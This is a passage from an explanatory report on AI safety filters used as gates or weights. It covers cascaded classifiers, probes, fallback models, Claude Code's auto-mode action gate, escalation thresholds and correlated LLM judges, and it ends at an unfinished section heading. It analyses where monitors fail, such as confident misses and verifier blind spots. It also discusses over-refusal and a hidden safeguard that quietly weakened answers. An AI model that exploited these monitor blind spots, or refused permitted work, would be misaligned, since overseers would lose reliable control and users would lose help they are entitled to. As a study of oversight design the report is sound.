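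A filter may be worth using even if most of the answers it blocks are harmless. This one prevents 95 harmful answers and causes 1,000 false rejections, so it is better than no filter if a harmful answer is more than about 11 times as bad as a false rejection.

### A cheap filter before a strong one

A developer can cut false rejections by using two filters in a row. A cheap filter checks every request, with a threshold so low that it flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. A stronger filter then checks only the flagged requests and decides which to stop. Suppose the cheap filter flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests, and the strong filter stops 95 of those 99 and 0.2 percent of the harmless requests that reach it:

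| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single filter | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cheap filter alone | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Cheap filter, then strong filter | 95 | 100 | 49% |

If the strong filter costs 50 times as much per request as the cheap one, the pair costs 7 percent of what it would cost to run the strong filter on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces this design, called a cascade, to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a cheap check quickly discarded most of the candidates. (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) comes from researchers at Google.)

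The pair can't catch a harmful request that the first filter passes, because the stronger filter never receives it. The stronger filter also has to recognize the harmless requests that the first one wrongly flagged. If both filters made the same mistakes, the pair would block all 50,000 of those requests.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. In the original design, one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this design raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running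 the model. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, which took 50 percent more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size, which passed roughly 10 percent of the traffic to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier read all the traffic, it accounted for 77 percent of the new system's compute.

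To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the smaller classifier with a **linear probe**. A probe takes the numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the chatbot has already computed these numbers, the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

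| System | Computing cost, original design = 100 | Requests refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last column comes from tests in which people tried to get forbidden answers. The four systems had 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious failures, too few to rank the last three reliably. The fall in cost is much clearer than the differences between those three.

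The refusal rate fell by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but in the paper's own tests the original design refused only 0.073 percent of requests. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two before it. At 0.05 percent, it would still refuse 500 of every million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the opening example, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be wrong.

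The final system also puts a weight inside a gate. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the large classifier, but its score still counts in the final decision. The system converts both probabilities to log-odds and combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an answer a 95 percent probability of harm and the classifier gives it 38 percent. In log-odds, these are 3 and −0.5. The combined score is 1.43, or a probability of 81 percent, so a gate at 50 percent would block an answer that the classifier alone would have passed. Combining scores works well here because the probe and the classifier agree less than two classifiers do, so each adds evidence that the other lacks.

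Filtering an answer as the model writes it creates another source of false rejections. The system computes a new score after every token, and a single score above the threshold blocks the rest of the answer. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1,000 chances to trigger the filter. To keep one stray score from blocking an answer, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and used a running average in deployment. In their tests, this smoothing also helped the probe catch more harmful answers at the same refusal rate.

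### Sending a request to a weaker model

A filter can also respond with something between a full answer and a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic applied this **fallback** to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user is notified and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn fallback off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

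Fallback is still a gate, because crossing the threshold alone determines which model answers. But false rejections do less harm, since a student with a harmless question about viruses still gets an answer. This justifies a stricter filter. If a wrong fallback is a fifth as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold formula lowers the 2 percent threshold from the earlier 50-to-1 example to 0.4 percent.

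This reasoning assumes that the weaker model can't do much of the harm the stronger one could. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 with fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so the gate removed the stronger model's advantage there.

Anthropic deliberately set the thresholds to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this on the grounds that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

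Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the burden is much heavier on people who work in the affected fields. One tester, seconds0, found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. This was a single test of a classifier that Anthropic has since changed, but it shows how far the rate for one kind of question can be from the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

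Anthropic then adjusted the gate several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false rejections in routine coding |
| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | New cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session |

A classifier may intervene less often because it has become more accurate or because the developer has decided to allow more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September reduction to a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities. For the August change, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no false acceptance rate. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from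 greater accuracy and how much from a looser rule.

Anthropic also offers vetted biologists and security researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The opening calculation helps explain why. If only 10 in a million requests from vetted users were harmful, the original filter would block about 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests would be harmful. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic says it is also "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Such signals could work as weights, raising or lowering a user's risk score without determining the outcome on their own.

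One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally hidden from users, who would have received worse answers without knowing why. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models. After a public outcry, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, though users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

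Secrecy also leaves the developer with less evidence of mistakes. A user who gets a quietly weakened answer will probably think the model is bad at the task, whereas a notice would let them report that the intervention was wrong.

### Gates on an agent's actions

An AI agent can delete files or publish private data, and filtering its final answer won't undo the damage, so the gate has to check each risky action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, and many stopped reading them carefully.

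Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes most of these decisions instead. Actions that only read files pass automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes/no verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If that verdict is to block, the same model considers the action again, reasoning before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

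| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning step lowers Youden's index for the real actions from 0.85 to 0.83. But the index weights the two error rates equally, while harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. In a set of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the reasoning step would prevent about 810 false rejections and let through one more dangerous action. That trade may be reasonable for a command that deletes a temporary file, but not for one that deletes a company's database.

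The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

How a system handles a block matters almost as much as its error rates. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block. If each block ended the session, the agent would be impractical for long tasks. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and tells it to look for a safer method without trying to get around the restriction. After a wrong block, the agent then usually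 needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in, or stops the agent if no user is available.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios involved tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services, and varied in how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. The scenarios were much more ambiguous than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent.

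A better classifier wouldn't fix all the misses in this test. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because simpler rules had already allowed them. The classifier missed 70 percent of the actions that did reach it. A developer who measures only the classifier will therefore overestimate the protection the whole system provides.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Still, the result is a reason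 not to compare a classifier with an ideal reviewer who reads every request.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

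Auto mode now also has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier is supposed to block these even if the user asks for them, and a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which was the source of most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but it will wrongly reject some genuine requests.

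### Removing posts and ranking them lower

Social platforms have long used both gates and weights on the same content. Removing a post is a gate. Ranking it lower in feeds, known as **demotion**, can be a weight. Suppose a platform multiplies each post's predicted interest by one minus its probability of breaking the rules. A post with a predicted interest of 0.8 and a violation probability of 0.62 scores 0.30 and appears below a harmless post with a predicted interest of 0.4. A gate that removes posts with a violation probability above 0.5 would take the first post down.

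If the classifier wrongly demotes a post instead of blocking it, the author loses some readers rather than all of them, but the difference can be small. If most people stop reading after 50 posts, they won't see a post that drops to 60th place.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided to rely less on automated filters and demotion. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the change as a return to free expression. Under the new policy, filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations and need "higher confidence" before acting (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025). Meta also said it would end most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and require more confidence for the rest.

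Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. The company had raised the thresholds of its automated systems and required several layers of review for some removals. It had also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and added new signals to others, so the effect of the higher thresholds alone is unknown.

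A platform can halve its wrongful removals by removing half as many posts, without becoming more accurate. If it removes 100 posts, 16 of them wrongly, and later removes 50, eight of them wrongly, 16 percent of its removals are still wrong. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals at Meta fell by as much as 50 percent.

The stronger evidence for Meta's decision is that the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same for all but two types of violation. This suggests that many of the removals Meta gave up had done little to reduce how much violating content people saw. But Meta had also relaxed some of its rules in January, so prevalence could have stayed level even if people saw more of the content that the old rules prohibited.

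A total also doesn't show whom the mistakes affect. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) pointed to reports that Meta's moderation errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Raising the threshold reduces such errors only if the wrongly flagged posts score below the new threshold. If the classifier gives a community's ordinary language very high scores for abuse, those posts will still be blocked.

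The main objection to demotion is that it is hard to notice and to appeal. Authors can tell when a post has been removed, but if it loses half its readers, they may think people weren't interested. Users had the same problem with Fable 5's secret safeguard. FIRE, a free-speech organization, prefers labels to both removal and "deboosting" because a label adds information and leaves readers to judge the post.

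Defenders of demotion can reply that it needn't be secret. A platform can notify the author, give the reason and offer an appeal, just as it can for a removal. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking their rules. Removing posts instead would make the penalty easier to see, but every post that the classifier got wrong would lose its remaining audience.

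An appeal against a post's demotion needs a different test from the original decision. The classifier may have been right to give the post a 30 percent probability of breaking the rules, even if the post turns out to be harmless. The reviewer should therefore decide whether the post breaks a rule, and if it doesn't, the platform should restore its ranking regardless of the classifier's score.

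## Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

A filter can pass the answers that look safe, stop the ones that look harmful, and hold the rest for a stronger judge or a person to review. Each escalation takes time and money, so the developer needs a rule for which cases are worth escalating.

Take the costs from the section on thresholds, where passing a harmful answer costs 50 and stopping a harmless one costs 1. Add a reviewer who is always right and costs 0.5 per case. For an answer with harm probability *p*, passing has an expected cost of 50*p* and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Review is cheaper than passing when *p* is above 0.01, and cheaper than stopping when *p* is below 0.5:

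| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of stopping | Cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.62 | 31.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | Stop |

If *A* is the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection and *C* the cost of a review, the filter should ask for a review when

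*C*/*A* < *p* < 1 − *C*/*R*

Chow worked out the original rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for errors that are all equally bad. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the version for errors that are not equally bad. In that version, no case is worth reviewing if the loss assigned to a review is above *AR*/(*A* + *R*), which here is 50/51, or about 0.98. That is the expected loss from an automatic decision at *p* = 0.02, where passing and stopping are about equally bad, so a review helps most there. If reviewers can't get through the whole queue, they should look at an answer with a 2 percent probability of harm before one with a 40 percent probability.

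Many systems instead escalate cases based on the judge's confidence. Lee and colleagues, for example, sent everything between 0.07 and 0.93 to another judge. A symmetrical band like this is right only if both errors are equally bad. If passing a harmful answer counts as a loss of 50, stopping a harmless one as 1, and a review as 0.5, the same band would pass an answer with a 5 percent probability of harm, for an expected loss of 2.5. It would also send a 90 percent case to review, when stopping it would have an expected loss of only 0.1.

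The band also depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. If the reviewer misses one harmful answer in ten, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 5*p*. The lower limit barely moves, but the upper limit falls from 0.5 to 0.083. Above that, stopping the answer has a lower expected loss than sending it to a reviewer who might make a mistake.

All this assumes that the probabilities are right. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are only a model's estimates, and they recommend choosing the limits from measured error rates. They add that a model can get a case wrong because the case is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. Most classifiers learn only the boundary between categories, so they may give an unfamiliar case a very confident score. Catching unfamiliar cases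 requires a separate check of how similar each case is to the training data.

### Setting the line with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a procedure that lets the developer set how often a judge's accepted verdicts must match people's. The judge picks the better of two texts, and the procedure needs a few hundred pairs that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the accepted verdicts that people disagree with and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It keeps the lowest threshold reached before that estimate exceeds the error rate the developer allows.

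Suppose a developer wants an error rate of at most 10 percent and tolerates a 10 percent chance of missing that target. At one confidence threshold, the judge decides 200 pairs itself and gets 15 wrong, an error rate of 7.5 percent. A judge with a true error rate of 10 percent would make 15 or fewer errors about 14 percent of the time, which is more than the developer tolerates, so the threshold fails. With 12 errors, the chance would be 3 percent and the threshold would pass.

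Jung and colleagues combined this with a cascade of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which each judge passes on the pairs it isn't confident about. On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85 percent agreement, they repeated the test 1,000 times with different labelled samples:

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
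| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, line fitted without a margin for chance | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the result when a developer trusts an overconfident judge's numbers without checking them. The cascade used GPT-4 for only 17.5 percent of its accepted verdicts.

The savings depend on how the judges' confidence is measured. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times with different examples of human preferences and averaged the results. On another benchmark, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. But with five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much and still accepted 60.9 percent of pairs.

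The guarantee covers the average accepted verdict. That isn't enough for a harm filter, because a judge can have high overall agreement and still miss most of the rare harmful answers. A developer who cares about missed harm should set a separate limit on the share of harmful answers that pass.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on chatbots absent from the labelled sample, it still met its targets in more than 90 percent of runs. A policy in training is a harder test because it changes in response to the judge.

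People can't easily settle the remaining cases either, and for many of them there is no reviewer who is always right. In a test with a 90 percent target, an average of 90 percent of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs that the cascade accepted, but only 82 percent did on the pairs it left undecided.

### Routing during training

In reinforcement learning, a strong judge may be too slow to score every answer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast reward model that compares two answers and also estimates how far the pair is from the model's training data. They sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model still decides near-ties between familiar answers, because people disagree about those too and a stronger judge may not help.

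On RM-Bench, a test of whether judges can look past an answer's style, sending the most uncertain pairs worked better than sending the same number at random:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The policies improved much less. Without routing, the trained policy had a win rate of 28.1 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Routing 18 percent of pairs by uncertainty raised this to 29.8 percent, and routing about as many at random gave 28.5 percent. But another run with random routing scored 26.5 percent, below the run without routing, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

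Routing a comparison to DeepSeek-R1 also changes how the reward is calculated. When the reward model compares two responses, the better one leads by the difference in their scores. When DeepSeek-R1 decides, its choice is treated as an almost certain win. If "almost certain" means 99 percent, every such choice becomes a lead of 4.6 points, so a mistake by DeepSeek-R1 can move the policy further than a mistake by the weaker reward model.

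Lee and colleagues found a clearer drawback. When gpt-4o-mini judged the uncertain responses to harmful prompts during training, the Llama policies refused 50 and 39 percent of a set of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 26 and 16 percent without the second judge. Safety did not clearly improve. The second judge's false rejections probably caused the extra refusals. In a sample of uncertain responses that people had labelled, gpt-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones but flagged 58 percent of the harmless ones. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, flagged 26 percent of the harmless ones.

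### Harmful answers that never look uncertain

Escalating uncertain cases can't correct mistakes the first judge makes confidently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes knowing when to ask for guidance as a key property of a cheap judge, and notes that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. In the test described in the first section, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, so those 30 would not have gone to a second judge.

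Raising the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 cut these confident misses from 11.2 to 1.9 percent of the harmful responses, or from 30 to 5. But it also raised the share of all responses sent onward from 19 to 63 percent. In the test set of 1,609 responses, that meant about 700 more reviews to give a second judge a chance to catch 25 more harmful responses.

At the costs from the start of this section, 700 reviews cost 350 and catching all 25 would save 1,250. The wider band would recover its cost if the reviewer caught at least 7 of the 25, before counting the reviewer's false rejections. In live traffic, where harmful answers are much rarer than one in six, each catch would take far more reviews.

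A stronger model may not catch even that many. Lee and colleagues audited 200 responses from late in training and found 10 that Jev had confidently passed but whose final human label was "harmful". The second judge from the training runs, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. Two frontier models, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught one. With only ten cases, the true share that either frontier model would catch could plausibly be as high as 40 percent.

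The labels are also unreliable. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the 10 responses was labeled harmful by both, so some of these misses may be borderline answers on which the models' labels matched the other annotator's. If so, escalating them to a person would mostly replace the judge's opinion with that of whichever reviewer was on duty.

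Confident misses also don't show up in a system's own statistics. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied cascades in which a cheap model answers and a verifier decides whether to accept the answer or call a stronger model. As measured by the verifier, the error rate among accepted answers stayed at 3 percent, while the true error rate of the delivered answers rose as high as 32 percent. The gap grew when the cheap model became more capable and shrank with a better verifier. The paper's theory also predicts that retraining the cheap model on accepted answers would reinforce the errors the verifier misses.

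A developer can find such errors only by checking answers that the judge passed, most simply by taking a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no harmful answers, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all passed answers are harmful. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a sample of about 3,000 with no harmful answers.

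### What a second opinion is worth

A second judge helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. Suppose two judges each get 10 percent of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on 4.5 percent, so the second judge would repeat almost half of the first one's mistakes.

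That correlation is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine language models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

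effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. The full panel was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two other sets of language questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Identifying the best member requires human labels, as does measuring how much a panel's errors overlap.

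Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

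The questions were unusually hard, since Kohli chose a third of them for high disagreement among people. But the result was almost the same in a test on choosing between chatbot answers, where the panel was 92.7 percent accurate and its nine judges were still worth 1.99 votes.

Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding what to escalate. When the nine judges split, the majority was wrong on 37 percent of items, four times as often as when they agreed. A developer can send split votes to people, as long as it also sends them a sample of the unanimous ones. People may also add more independent evidence than another model would. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on these questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, although the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

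### What reviewers do with a score

People lose much of that independence if they copy the judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The AI rater searched the web and gave 50 verdicts on each sentence. The most common verdict became its final verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched.

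The AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of the workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the workers. Sending only those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff because it worked best on this same set of sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be slightly smaller.

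They then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI rater's output and looked at the same 280 sentences:

| What the worker saw | When the AI rater was right | When the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
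| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

When the AI rater was right, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did best, at 86 percent, but they also followed it when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this over-reliance, even though the score showed workers that confidence was low in every case. Workers who saw only search results, or who saw opposing arguments, relied too little on that material and may have ignored it.

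The selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. When the AI rater was right, workers with quotations scored 79.3 percent and those without help scored 71.3 percent. When it was wrong, the two groups scored 64.0 and 61.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The whole system reached 91.3 percent with a majority vote of workers who saw quotations.

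The benefit didn't last. In a later round, after the pool of workers had more practice, their average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate. A developer who tests a review screen only once, with new reviewers, may therefore keep using it after it has started to lower their accuracy.

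The participants were paid crowdworkers checking facts, so moderators or doctors may behave differently. Still, the results suggest showing reviewers the evidence by default and using the score only to decide which cases they see. If reviewers need to see the AI's verdict, the system can ask for their own decision first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance.

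To check whether reviewers are doing their job, the developer can add some of the judge's known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. The rate at which reviewers overrule the judge can't show this, because a rate of 2 percent could mean that the judge is nearly always right or that nobody is checking.

### When the score counts as the decision

The question of who is really deciding also arises in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision.

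SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained only its general method and argued that it merely supplied information, while the bank made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

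In this report's terms, SCHUFA described its score as a weight, but the banks used it as a gate. The ruling is based on how people use a score in practice, so adding a reviewer who nearly always follows the score may not take a system outside Article 22. Under the ruling, the company that supplies a score can also be responsible for the decision, even if another company sends the rejection letter. Most filters on a chatbot's answers don't affect anyone seriously enough for the article to apply, but a score that screens job applicants could.

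In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a complex formula isn't enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal didn't redefine what counts as a decision, so it would leave the reasoning in the SCHUFA case largely intact. Developers should check the current wording before relying on either version.

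## Grading essays and exams with AI

Testing companies combined human and automated judgments long before chatbots, and one of them, ETS, has used the same program both as a gate and as a weight. ETS runs the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Its e-rater program measures features of an essay such as organization, grammar, spelling and vocabulary, and adds these measurements up with weights fitted to predict human scores.

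ETS used e-rater for a **check score** in the GRE. A person graded each essay, and the machine's score only determined whether a second person read the essay. In the TOEFL, e-rater gave a **contributing score**, which counted towards the result alongside a human score.

### One essay under both designs

Suppose a person gives a GRE essay 4 out of 6 and e-rater gives it 5.2. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, set the largest acceptable gap between the two scores at 0.5. The gap here is 1.2, so a second person reads the essay and the student gets the average of the two human scores, with e-rater's score left out. If the second reader gives a 5, the student gets 4.5.

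For the TOEFL, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the "e-rater"® Scoring Engine for the "TOEFL"®*, recommended wider limits of 1.5 for the independent task, where students argue for their own opinion, and 1.0 for the integrated task, where they write about a text and a lecture. If both scores count equally, our essay would get 4.6 under the independent limit, but under the integrated limit the gap between the scores would be too large for e-rater's to count.

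The TOEFL design therefore puts a weight inside a gate. With equal weights and a limit of 1.5, the machine can never move a score by more than 0.75. This cap matters if students learn to fool the machine. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes a test in which writing experts tried to trick an early version of e-rater. They got inflated scores in 26 of 30 attempts, and repeating whole paragraphs worked especially well. Later versions send such essays straight to a person.

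### A machine that is always half a point generous

Now suppose that e-rater gives every essay half a point too much. Without the bias, our essay would have received 4.7 from the machine and an average of 4.35. With the bias, its average is 4.6. Every other essay's average also rises by a quarter point, unless the bias pushes the gap between the human and machine scores past the limit.

Under the check, the bias makes no difference to this essay, because a gap of 0.7 would also have called for a second reader. The bias mostly causes unnecessary second readings. If the human score is 4 and an unbiased machine would give 4.2, the biased machine gives 4.7, which triggers a second reading.

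But the check doesn't fully remove the bias, because the machine's score still determines which human scores get a second look. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 and the machine, which scores too generously, gives it a 4.5. If the first reader is too harsh and gives it a 3, a second reader steps in and can raise the result to 3.5. If the first reader is too generous and gives it a 5, the gap is exactly 0.5, which is too small to trigger a second reading, so the 5 stands. An unbiased machine would have given the essay a 4, and both scores would have been checked. So although people still give all the scores, harsh ones get corrected more often than generous ones.

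Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately added a bias to the GRE's check score. This raised the need for extra readings by 5 to 8 percent, but the final writing scores' agreement with all-human scoring improved, probably because the extra readings brought more essays closer to the all-human procedure.

### Differences between groups, and noise in human scores

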